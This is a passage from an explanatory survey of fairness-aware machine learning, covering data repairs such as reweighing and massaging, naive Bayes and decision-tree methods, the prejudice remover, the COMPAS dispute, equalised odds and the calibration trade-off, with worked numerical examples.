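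Reweighing leaves the labels alone and makes some records count for more than others in training. The weight for each combination of sex and decision is the number of people one would expect if sex and decision were unrelated, divided by the actual number:

weight = P(sex) × P(decision) / P(sex and decision).

Half of the ten applicants are women and 60% of the ten were hired, so one would expect 30% to be women who were hired. The actual figure is 20%, so these women get a weight of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5.

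| Combination | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Women rejected | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Men hired | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Men rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Some learning algorithms cannot handle weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders proposed copying some training records and dropping others until each combination of group and label has its expected number of records. Uniform sampling picks the records at random within each combination, while preferential sampling picks those nearest the borderline. In this example, preferential sampling would copy applicants 8 and 5 and drop applicants 7 and 4, whose labels massaging changes.

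All three repairs widen the ethnic gap in this example. Originally, five of the six native applicants got a job, but only one of the four non-native applicants did (applicant 4), a gap of 58 percentage points. After massaging changes his label, every native applicant counts as hired and every non-native applicant as rejected. Preferential sampling has the same result, and reweighing widens the gap to 70 points. Ten records are too few to show how often this happens, but Kamiran and colleagues warn that removing discrimination by sex may introduce discrimination by age, and they left handling several protected attributes to later work.

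Repairing the training set also does not guarantee a fair classifier, as they acknowledge. Suppose a classifier sees only the job type and predicts the more common decision for each. Trained on the original labels, it hires everyone who applied for board and healthcare jobs and nobody who applied for education jobs. It therefore hires all five men and two of the women, a gap of 60 points. Trained on the massaged labels, it hires only the board applicants, who are three of the men and one of the women. The gap in the data is now zero, but the predictions still have a gap of 40 points because job type remains a proxy for sex.

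### The price in accuracy

If a classifier reproduced every recorded decision, removing the discrimination would force it to get some of them wrong. Kamiran and Calders calculated the minimum number of errors. Let db be the number of people in the disadvantaged group, dw the number in the favoured group and d the total. Suppose the classifier changes k predictions in each group, accepting k more people from the disadvantaged group and k fewer from the favoured group.

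1. It now disagrees with 2k labels, so its accuracy falls by 2k/d.
2. The disadvantaged group's rate rises by k/db and the favoured group's falls by k/dw. The discrimination score therefore falls by k/db + k/dw, which equals kd/(db × dw).
3. Dividing the first result by the second gives the price: accuracy lost = 2 × (db/d) × (dw/d) × discrimination removed.

No other classifier that accepts the same number of people does better. The other two kinds of mistake, accepting a man whose label is negative and rejecting a woman whose label is positive, both lower accuracy and raise the score.

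For the ten applicants, the loss of accuracy is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or two wrong predictions. The Census Income file has 16,192 women and 32,650 men, so removing each point of discrimination lowers accuracy by 2 × 0.332 × 0.668 = 0.443 points. Removing the whole gap of 19.45 points lowers accuracy by about 8.6 points, which means changing the predictions for some 2,100 women and as many men. If the number of acceptances may vary, changing predictions only in the smaller group loses less accuracy, because each change there moves the group's acceptance rate further. The loss per point is then the smaller group's share of the population, and the total falls to 6.4 points.

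These accuracy losses are measured against the labels. If applicant 7 was rejected and applicant 4 was hired because of prejudice, the classifier with two "mistakes" got all ten decisions right. This defence is weaker for the census file because its labels record what people earned, though a bank might still have good reasons not to repeat a pay gap in its own decisions.

Removing discrimination reduces accuracy less when the classifier already makes mistakes, as real classifiers do. If a classifier is right 86% of the time and someone changes 100 of its predictions at random, about 86 correct predictions become wrong and 14 wrong ones become correct, a net loss of 72. Kamiran and Calders proved that the accuracy lost per point of discrimination removed is 2 × accuracy − 1 times the loss for a perfect classifier, here 0.72 times, assuming that the changes are unrelated to where the mistakes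 are.

Most classifiers give each person a score, so they can do better than changing predictions at random. Changing the prediction for someone whose chance of a positive label is p lowers the expected number of correct predictions by |2p − 1|, which is 0.2 for applicant 7, at 40%, and 0.96 for applicant 6, at 2%. A classifier that starts with the most doubtful cases can remove the first part of the discrimination with little loss of accuracy, but the loss per change grows as it runs out of such cases, so its accuracy follows a curve instead of a straight line.

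The simplest way to do this is a different cut-off for each group. Hiring women who score at least 40% and men who score at least 70% gives three jobs to each sex. But this requires the employer to know each applicant's sex and apply a stricter standard to men, which breaks Kamiran and Calders' condition. They treated the results of such cut-offs as an upper limit that methods without access to the attribute could try to approach.

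### Results on the census file

Kamiran and Calders combined five versions of their repairs with five classifiers. They divided the census file into ten parts, trained on nine repaired parts, tested on the unrepaired tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

In tests that withheld sex at prediction, a classifier that copies the majority label among a person's seven nearest neighbours initially had a discrimination score of 17.93%. Deleting the sex column lowered the score only slightly, while preferential sampling lowered it to 0.11%. In tests that let the classifier use sex, preferential sampling lowered a decision tree's score from 16.48% to 3.32% and its accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%. (The 2013 chapter gives an accuracy of 84.44% for a tree with the same discrimination score.) Overall, the results with and without sex were very similar.

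The decision tree lost 1.75 points of accuracy, whereas by the formula above, removing 13.16 points of discrimination through random changes would have lowered accuracy by about 4.2 points, or 3.1 if the number of positive predictions could vary. The comparison supports concentrating on borderline cases. Massaging and preferential sampling, which do so, gave the best combinations of accuracy and discrimination. Reweighing and uniform sampling, which ignore the borderline, did less well, though reweighing kept accuracy high.

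The choice of classifier mattered too. In a separate test of massaging, Kamiran and Calders varied the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour classifier from 1 to 19, and both accuracy and discrimination rose with the number. Averaging over more people reduces the effect of a few odd labels, but it probably also reduces the effect of the labels that massaging corrects, which makes the classifier harder to repair through its data.

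Luong, Ruggieri and Turini proposed another way to remove discrimination in 2011, alongside their nearest-neighbour method. They would relabel the people whom situation testing identifies as victims. Massaging stops when the rates are equal, whereas their relabelling continues until similar people have consistent labels. Kamiran and Calders thought the result might be more acceptable legally because fewer unlawful inconsistencies would remain, but doubted it would produce a classifier without discrimination.

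### Three naive Bayes methods

In 2010, Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer changed the classifier instead. They used naive Bayes, which starts with the overall odds of a positive label and multiplies them by a factor for each feature. For the ten applicants, the starting odds are six to four. A feature twice as common among hired people as among rejected people doubles the odds. The method is called "naive" because it treats the features as independent once the label is known.

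A classifier can greatly enlarge a gap in its training data. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, trained naive Bayes on part of the census file, where the share of people with high incomes was 19 points higher among men than among women. In the classifier's predictions, the gap was 33 points with the sex column and 27 without it. They attributed the increase to the tendency of simple models to neglect small groups, such as women with high incomes. Double counting is another likely cause, since the classifier treats being a man, being married and being a husband as three separate reasons to predict a high income.

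Calders and Verwer's first method adjusts each sex's probability of a positive decision to close the gap between them. Their second trains one model on the men and another on the women, then balances the two. The women among the ten applicants start with odds of two to three for a positive decision, and the men with four to one. Changing both to three to two would multiply every woman's odds by 2.25 and every man's by 0.375. In practice, the algorithm keeps adjusting until the discrimination score of the predictions is close to zero.

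The third method adds a hidden label, which stands for the decision each person would have received without discrimination. In this model, the features depend on the hidden label, and the recorded label depends on both the hidden label and the person's sex. Because nobody can observe the hidden label, the algorithm alternates between estimating the probability that each person's hidden label is positive and refitting the model using those estimates.

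The hidden label comes closest to describing how prejudice gets into records, but the pair of models performed best in Calders and Verwer's tests. Using the pair requires a person's sex at prediction, to choose between the models. Their paper was influential and received an award ten years later, as TU Delft reported in *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020).

### Decision trees that avoid proxies

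The algorithm builds a decision tree by repeatedly choosing the question that best separates positive from negative labels. Gini impurity, one measure of how mixed a group is, equals 1 − (p² + q²), where p and q are the shares of the two labels. It is 0 if everyone has the same label and 0.5 if the labels are evenly divided. For the ten applicants it is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48. To judge a question, the algorithm calculates the impurity on each side of the split and averages the two, weighted by group size.

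*Discrimination aware decision tree learning* (Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, 2010) changed how the algorithm selects the questions in a decision tree. It measures how well each question separates men from women as well as how well it separates the labels, and looks for questions that are informative about the label but not about sex. The table shows how much three questions reduce label impurity and sex impurity among the ten applicants.

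| Question | Reduction in impurity of decisions | Reduction in impurity of sex |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an education job? | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Is it a board job? | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Is the applicant native? | 0.16 | 0 |

An ordinary tree would choose the first of these questions. If it stopped there, it would reject the three education applicants, all women, and hire everyone else. Subtracting the second column from the first reverses the order, putting ethnicity first. A tree that used only the ethnicity question would hire three men and three women, for a discrimination score of zero, but it would reject every non-native applicant. An analyst would have to protect ethnicity too, leaving the algorithm fewer useful questions.

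On the census data, changing the questions in the decision tree did little by itself to reduce discrimination. Kamiran and colleagues called this a "surprising failure" and could not explain it. Leaf relabelling, a form of post-processing, worked much better. A tree's leaves are the groups it sorts people into, and everyone in a leaf gets the same prediction. The method changes the prediction for the leaf that gives the largest drop in discrimination per point of accuracy lost, and repeats this until discrimination is low enough.

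A tree that sorts the ten applicants by job type and hires everyone in board and healthcare jobs has a gap of 60 points and gets nine decisions right. Rejecting the healthcare applicants would cut the gap by 20 points, with one fewer correct decision. Hiring the education applicants would remove the whole gap, with three fewer correct decisions, but only because the tree would then hire everybody. A real tree has many more leaves, so the changes can be much finer. On the census file, relabelling reduced discrimination to 0% with what Kamiran and colleagues described as reasonably high accuracy.

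Relabelling lets the analyst check the result and continue until it is satisfactory, at least on the data used for checking, but it works only for trees. Repaired training data can be used with any classifier, though the analyst can't check the result until the classifier has been trained.

### The prejudice remover

Kamishima and colleagues put the constraint into the learning algorithm as a penalty, known as a regulariser. They used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. The algorithm searches for the weights that minimise

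−log-likelihood + ηR + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights).

The first term measures how badly the probabilities fit the labels, and the last is a standard guard against overfitting. R is the prejudice remover:

R = sum over people and outcomes of P(outcome | person) × ln[P(outcome | group) / P(outcome)].

P(outcome | group) is the average prediction for the person's group, and P(outcome) is the average for everyone. If the two groups have equal averages, every logarithm is zero, so R is zero. If a model predicted an 80% chance of a job for the five men and 40% for the five women, R would be 0.86. The analyst chooses η, which sets how much fit the algorithm gives up to reduce R.

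Kamishima and colleagues tested the method on 16,281 records from the census file.

| Method | Accuracy | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with sex | 85.1% | 0.189 |
| Logistic regression without sex | 85.0% | 0.184 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 5 | 84.2% | 0.143 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 15 | 80.1% | 0.050 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 30 | 76.9% | 0.010 |
| Naive Bayes with sex | 82.2% | 0.332 |
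| Naive Bayes without sex | 82.6% | 0.267 |
| Calders and Verwer's pair of models | 81.3% | −0.002 |

The prejudice remover achieved very little at its last setting, where its accuracy was 76.9%. About 24% of the people in the file had high incomes, so a classifier that predicted a low income for everybody would be right about 76% of the time, with no discrimination. Calders and Verwer's pair of models removed essentially all the discrimination and still made useful predictions, with an accuracy of 81.3%.

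Kamishima and colleagues argued that their penalty can lead the algorithm to rely on features unrelated to sex, whereas Calders and Verwer's adjustment raises the odds of all women alike, including those who are poor credit risks. They tested this on artificial data with two features. One was a random number x with the same distribution in both groups. The other was x + 1 in one group and x − 1 in the other. The label depended on the sum of the two features, so it favoured the group with x + 1.

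Without the penalty, the algorithm gave the two features equal weights of about 11. With a strong penalty, the weights were about 55 and −53 in one group and 56 and −54 in the other. Kamishima and colleagues took the slightly smaller second weight as a sign that the algorithm tended to ignore the biased feature. That reading is doubtful because the two weights are nearly equal in size, but the outcome supports them. With the model's constants included, the score is roughly 2x − 0.5 in both groups, so the shift of 1 in either direction has cancelled out.

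The cancellation depends on separate weights for each group, so the model needs the protected attribute to make predictions, as the pair of naive Bayes models does. The search for weights also became unreliable under very strong penalties, because the algorithm could stop at a solution better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

### Sanitising the rules

The methods described so far try to equalise the rates for whole groups. Sara Hajian and Josep Domingo-Ferrer instead returned to the association rules of 2008. They aimed to change records until discriminatory rules no longer appeared in the data (Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer, 2013; *Direct and Indirect Discrimination Prevention Methods*; Hajian's doctoral thesis, 2013).

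Direct rule protection brings a rule's extended lift below the threshold α. In the example, 60% of the women and 40% of all ten applicants were rejected, so the rule "women → rejected" has an extended lift of 1.5. After massaging, both rates are 40% and the lift is 1. But the lift can also fall without helping anyone. Labelling two more men as rejected in the original data would raise the overall rate to 60% and bring the lift down to 1, but no more women would be hired.

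A second technique, rule generalisation, alters records so that a rule about a protected group becomes a special case of a legitimate rule, such as one against hiring people with too little experience. Indirect rule protection addresses redlining rules, which contain only proxies for the protected group.

In *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013), Hajian tested these methods on the census and German credit files with thresholds from 1.2 to 1.7, and reported that they removed the discrimination while preserving data quality. The German file has coding errors, but researchers can still use it to check whether the algorithms remove the rules they target. Hajian also combined the methods with techniques for hiding people's identities. The combination reduced data quality little or no more than protecting privacy alone.

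Working rule by rule can catch discrimination in small contexts that massaging would miss. But a file can contain more than a million such rules, as the German one did, and fixing one can affect many others.

### Explained and unexplained differences

Most of these methods treat the whole gap between groups as discrimination. Žliobaitė and colleagues, including Kamiran and Calders themselves, objected in 2011 that some of it may have a legitimate explanation. They pointed to the census file, in which women worked an average of 36.4 hours a week and men 42.4. A method that gave both sexes the same predicted income would be paying men less per hour. (Their table also gives average incomes of $10,900 and $30,400, but these seem to be misprinted percentages. About 11% of the women and 30% of the men in the file had high incomes.)

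In the best-known example, graduate schools at the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants in 1973. A 1975 study compared men and women who had applied to the same departments and found a small bias in favour of women. Women had more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

Žliobaitė and colleagues invented a version with 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Most of the women apply for medicine, which is harder to get into, and most of the men apply for computer science. This time there is also some prejudice against women.

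| | Women applying | Women admitted | Men applying | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 800 | 120 (15%) | 200 | 50 (25%) |
| Computer science | 200 | 70 (35%) | 800 | 360 (45%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 190 (19%) | 1,000 | 410 (41%) |

The total gap is 22 points. To find out how much of it the choice of programme explains, Žliobaitė and colleagues estimate each programme's admission rate without prejudice as the average of its rates for men and women, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At those rates the university would have admitted 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24% of the women, and 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 40% = 36% of the men. So the choice of programme explains 12 points of the gap, and the other 10 are discrimination.

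Using each programme's actual admission rate instead would count some of the discrimination as explained. The rates are 17% for medicine (170 of 1,000) and 43% for computer science (430 of 1,000), which would make the explained part of the gap 15.6 points and leave only 6.4. Medicine's rate is low partly because most of its applicants were women, who faced prejudice. Treating that rate as the programme's true standard would carry the prejudice over from sex to programme, which is redlining. The simple average avoids this if men and women in each programme are equally able and the prejudice helps men as much as it hurts women.

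Removing the whole 22-point gap would overcorrect. The university could admit 30% of each sex by taking 26% of the women and 14% of the men in medicine, and 46% of the women and 34% of the men in computer science. Each programme would then favour women by 12 points.

The total can also hide discrimination. If the four admission rates in the table stay the same, but 80% of the women apply for computer science and 80% of the men for medicine, the university admits 31% of the women and 29% of the men. By the discrimination score, women are slightly favoured, although their admission rate is 10 points lower than men's in both programmes. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

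Local massaging, proposed by Žliobaitė and colleagues, changes labels separately within each programme until both sexes reach the average admission rate. In the main example, it would change 40 women in medicine and 10 in computer science from rejected to admitted, and 10 men in medicine and 40 in computer science from admitted to rejected. These 100 changes would leave the explained gap of 12 points, whereas ordinary massaging would make 220 changes and remove the whole gap, including the explained part. Local preferential sampling also works within each programme, but it copies and drops records instead of changing labels.

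They tested both on the census file by treating each of the other columns in turn as the explanation. The ordinary methods overcorrected, especially when the explanation was marital status. The local methods reduced the unexplained gap to nearly zero in almost every case, and accuracy fell by at most 5%. They were less effective on the Dutch census, where there was less redlining to correct.

The results depend heavily on which column counts as an explanation. Race explained none of the gap between the sexes in the US file, while family relationship explained much of it. But that column reveals the sex of many married people, so accepting it as an explanation comes close to saying that women earn less because they are women. Žliobaitė and colleagues left the choice to lawyers and experts in the field. When several factors matter, such as hours and experience, they suggested grouping people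 with similar values and comparing men and women within each group. With too many factors, each group contains only one person, and discrimination can no longer be detected.

Their method also assumes that the past decisions contained only direct discrimination. A university could meet the method's standard in every programme and still give fewer places to the subjects that women tend to choose. The calculation would count the resulting gap as explained, because it takes the differences between the programmes' admission standards as given.

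## 2012–2018: competing definitions of a fair classifier

Most of the early repairs aimed for a discrimination score of zero, a goal that researchers now call demographic parity. Žliobaitė and colleagues had objected that part of a gap may have a legitimate explanation. Other computer scientists raised a more basic problem, which is that a decision maker can accept two groups at equal rates and still treat members of one group badly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave three examples:

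- A firm invites unqualified minority candidates to interview, in the right proportion, and later cites their poor results as a reason not to bother with the minority.
- An advertiser shows an ad to equal shares of two groups, but picks people in one group who are likely to want the product and people in the other who are not. Anyone who clicks then probably belongs to the first group.
- In one group the most talented students go into engineering, and in the other they go into finance. An employer who ignores group membership and recruits from finance gets the best people from one group and weaker people from the other, even if the numbers are equal.

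### Similar people, similar treatment

Dwork and colleagues proposed that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. Their definition needs a distance d(x, y) between any two people, running from 0 for people who are identical as far as the decision is concerned to 1 for people who have nothing relevant in common. The classifier M gives each person a probability of each outcome, so the final decision is partly a lottery. It is fair if, for every pair of people,

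D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

For a yes-or-no decision, D is the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. Mathematicians call this limit a Lipschitz condition. Many classifiers satisfy it, including one that gives everybody the same chance. The bank may choose whichever suits its business best, and can find it with a standard technique called linear programming.

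The condition rules out an ordinary cut-off, because two applicants just above and just below it are almost identical, but one is certain of a loan and the other has no chance. A bank would have to raise the chance of a loan gradually with the applicant's score, so some people would be refused by chance while others with slightly weaker applications were accepted.

Dwork and colleagues also worked out when their condition produces demographic parity. The largest gap the condition allows between two groups equals the earthmover distance between them, which is the average distance the members of one group would have to move to match the other. If the women and men can all be paired off, each woman with a man at a distance of 0.05, the discrimination score cannot exceed 5 points.

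If the groups are far apart, requiring that similar people be treated similarly gives little protection. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people belong to a minority, and the distance measure, based on something like credit score, separates the 1,000 into two widely spaced clusters. The weaker cluster contains 90 people from the minority and 90 from the majority, and the stronger one contains 10 and 810. A lender could send everyone in the weaker cluster a hostile message instead of a loan offer, driving away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority without treating any two similar people differently. For such cases, Dwork and colleagues proposed a form of affirmative action that requires demographic parity, keeps the similarity condition within each group, and departs from it between groups as little as possible.

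Dwork and colleagues' framework needs a distance measure, which defines how similar two people are, but they did not supply one. They called justifying the measure one of the most challenging parts of the framework. They suggested that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision. Credit scores already serve as a rough measure of similarity, but a score that undervalues a group would make its strong members look similar to weaker people from other groups. Dwork and colleagues therefore allowed the measure to be adjusted so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other group. Alvarez and Ruggieri later made a similar adjustment when they compared a woman earning 90,000 with men earning 105,000.

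Later proposals replaced one difficult requirement with another. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) describes a proposal by Christina Ilvento that relies on a human arbiter to judge similarity. Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model.

### Hiding the group from the learner

Another approach is to change the features so that no learning algorithm can infer the protected attribute from them. In 2013 Richard Zemel and colleagues, including Dwork, proposed learning a fair representation. Their program replaces each person's features with a new description that keeps as little information as possible about the person's group while preserving other information. It learns the description and the classifier together. In *Learning Fair Classifiers* (2015), Zafar, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues pointed out that the search may not find the best solution,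 and that accuracy depends on the size of the new description, which the analyst has to guess.

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) first test how well the other features reveal a person's group. They train a model to guess each person's group from those features and calculate its balanced error rate, the average of its error rates for the two groups. Guessing by coin toss gives 50%, and features that reveal the group completely give 0%.

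They linked this error rate to the four-fifths rule. Suppose an employer hires a share β of the women and a share π of the men. Someone who sees only the decisions could guess that everyone hired is a man and everyone rejected is a woman. The guess is wrong for β of the women and 1 − π of the men, so its balanced error rate is (β + 1 − π) / 2. An employer on or below the four-fifths threshold has a π of at least β / 0.8, or 1.25β. The error rate is then at most

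(β + 1 − 1.25β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8.

In the earlier example of 45% of women and 60% of men, the error rate is 42.5%, and the limit is 44.4%.

The employer's decisions came from the features, so the features must predict sex at least as well as the decisions do. An auditor can therefore sometimes rule out a violation of the four-fifths rule without seeing the employer's algorithm. If no model can predict sex from the features with an error rate as low as 1/2 − β/8, then no employer who uses only these features and hires at least a fraction β of the women can fail the rule.

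The guarantee is weaker for selective employers. If the best guess has an error rate of 45%, the certificate covers only employers who hire more than 40% of the women. An employer who hires 8% of the women and 18% of the men would fail the rule badly, even though the features could pass the test. The auditor also has to assume that no better guesser exists.

If the features fail the test, Feldman and colleagues repair them. In an invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repair gives both groups an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75, and keeps everyone's rank within their own sex. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. A partial repair moves each score only part of the way to its repaired value. The repair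 leaves the labels unchanged, although *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a guide to such methods, describes the version in the AIF360 software toolkit as changing them.

The method repairs each feature separately, so combinations of features can still reveal a person's group. Suppose half the people in each group have a degree and half have savings. If the graduates are the savers in one group and the non-savers in the other, neither feature needs repair, but the two together reveal everyone's group.

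It also uses the protected attribute to adjust each applicant's score, much as separate cut-offs for each group would. Feldman and colleagues acknowledged that it resembles selection practices that had come under legal scrutiny. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that a city had committed disparate treatment by discarding a firefighters' promotion test because the results differed by race. One alternative is to rank people within groups defined by a proxy, as Texas did when it guaranteed places at the state university to the top tenth of every high school class.

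On the census file, a full repair lowered Feldman and colleagues' measure of accuracy, 100% minus the balanced error rate, from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit file, with age as the protected attribute, it fell from about 72% to 50%, the score expected from random guessing. The census result may make the method look better than it is. The method handles only features with a natural order, so Feldman and colleagues deleted the others first. These would include family relationship, one of the strongest proxies for sex in the file.

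### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the definition of a fair score became a subject of public argument. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examined COMPAS, a program sold by the company Northpointe that rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. The journalists matched the scores with court and jail records, counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated any score above 4 as "higher risk".

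| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of "higher risk" people who reoffended | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the program rated higher risk, was almost twice as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders it rated low risk, was much higher for white defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that among people who did not reoffend, black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a higher-risk rating. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and type of charge reduced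 this to 1.72 times, so differences in these factors account for only part of the gap.

Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating meant about the same for both groups, since roughly six in ten people in each group who received one reoffended (last row of the table). This property is called predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the program was also well calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

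Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year file, which put the reoffending rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. Correcting this lowers the figures in the last row but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity that ProPublica reported remains.

### Equalised odds

ProPublica's complaint corresponds to a definition published the same year. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that demographic parity can forbid a perfect classifier. If 90% of one group and 80% of another will repay their loans, a bank that somehow knew exactly who would repay could not lend to those people and nobody else. They proposed equalised odds, which compares people who had the same actual outcome:

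P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Y is the actual outcome, Ŷ the prediction and A the group. The equation requires equal true positive rates across groups when y = 1 and equal false positive rates when y = 0. A perfect classifier always satisfies both requirements. Equal opportunity, a weaker version, requires only equal true positive rates. In lending, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group.

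Hardt and colleagues post-process a model's scores to satisfy either equal opportunity or equalised odds. Equal opportunity needs only a separate cut-off for each group. Equalised odds requires two rates to match across groups at once, which usually also means making some decisions at random.

The COMPAS table shows how this works if only the two ratings are available. The false positive and true positive rates are 44.8% and 72.0% for black defendants, and 23.5% and 52.3% for white defendants. Apart from giving everybody the same rating, the best way to equalise them is to do the following:

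1. Pick 14.5% of the higher-risk black defendants at random and rerate them as low risk. Both of the group's rates shrink by 14.5%, to 38.3% and 61.6%.
2. Pick 19.4% of the low-risk white defendants at random and rerate them as higher risk. Their false positive rate rises to 23.5 + 0.194 × 76.5 = 38.3%, and their true positive rate to 52.3 + 0.194 × 47.7 = 61.6%.

A lottery would give about 311 white defendants a worse rating, and about 221 of them did not reoffend. Using the full ten-point score would waste less information, but a court would still struggle to defend the lottery.

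Hardt and colleagues tested the definitions on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They imagined a lender who breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account, and calculated how much of the maximum profit the lender would keep under each definition.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
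| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With a single cut-off for everyone, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white people in the same position. Under demographic parity, they were more likely to qualify. Equalised odds cost the lender far more than equal opportunity because the scores were less accurate for minorities. Under equalised odds, the lender has to predict everyone as badly as the group it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues considered this an advantage, because the lender pays for its poor predictions and can improve them by collecting better data.

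They were careful not to present equalised odds as proof of fairness. They constructed two cases with identical statistics for group, score and outcome. In one, the score adds points for race or for a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the score uses only income, which directly affects repayment and differs between the groups. Most people would object more to the first score, but no test based only on group, score and outcome can tell the two cases apart.

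### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

Northpointe and ProPublica wanted different kinds of fairness, and in general no score can provide both. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 defendants in one group will reoffend, and 200 of the 1,000 in another. If a program flags 70% of the reoffenders in each group, and 70% of the people it flags in each group reoffend, then it wrongly flags 30% of the non-reoffenders in the first group (150 of 500) but only 7.5% in the second (60 of 800).

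| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 150 | 60 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

The rating means the same thing in both groups, and the program catches the same share of reoffenders, but an innocent member of the first group is four times as likely to be flagged. The mistakes are proportional to the number of reoffenders, and the first group has more reoffenders and fewer innocent people to share the mistakes. Chouldechova gives the general formula:

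false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × true positive rate,

where p is the share of the group who reoffend, known as the base rate, and v is the share of flagged people who do. If v and the true positive rate are the same for both groups, the false positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are, or if there are no false positives at all.

In ProPublica's file, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova calculated that the program would have to miss about 70% of black reoffenders if black defendants were to have the same false positive rate as white defendants and a higher-risk rating were to be correct as often for them as it was for white defendants. She thought it would be better, at least in some cases, to give up predictive parity. The lottery above does this, and after it 63% of the higher-risk black defendants would be reoffenders, compared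 with 51% of the higher-risk white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They asked for calibration in each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both. Call these averages y and x. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to its number of reoffenders. In the example this gives two equations:

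500x + 500y = 500

800x + 200y = 200

The first equation simplifies to x + y = 1 and the second to 4x + y = 1, so x = 0 and y = 1. Every reoffender gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and other solutions would exist.

The proof makes no assumptions about how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to judges as much as to software. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can even come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found that calibration is compatible with equalising a single type of error, such as false negatives, but that no method does this better than taking an existing classifier and randomising some of its predictions.

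### Training under constraints

Post-processing for equalised odds needs the protected attribute for every decision. Zafar and colleagues wanted a classifier that used it only in training, and that met the four-fifths rule or any similar ratio. They worked with classifiers that add up a person's weighted features to get a total d, and accept the person if d is positive. Such an algorithm finds good weights through many small adjustments. The ratio of acceptance rates is a poor guide for this, because a small adjustment usually changes nobody's decision and leaves the ratio where it was. Zafar and colleagues therefore limited the covariance between the protected attribute and d:

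−c ≤ (1/N) × sum of (z − z̄) × d ≤ c.

Here z is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, z̄ is its average, N is the number of people, and c is a limit the analyst chooses. For standard classifiers such as logistic regression, the problem remains convex, so the algorithm, unlike the prejudice remover, cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The analyst can instead limit the loss of accuracy and minimise the covariance.

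The covariance equals z̄(1 − z̄) times the difference between the groups' average totals, so the constraint equalises average totals, not acceptance rates. Suppose four people in one group have totals of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four in the other have −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both averages and the covariance are 0, but the classifier accepts three people from the first group and one from the second. Zafar and colleagues found that in practice a smaller covariance went with more equal acceptance rates, but the analyst still needs to check those rates.

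In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) turned the task of training a fair classifier into a series of ordinary classification problems. Their method sets a penalty for violating the fairness constraint and uses it to adjust how heavily each person's prediction is penalized. It works with many definitions of fairness and with any learning algorithm that can weight some mistakes more heavily than others.

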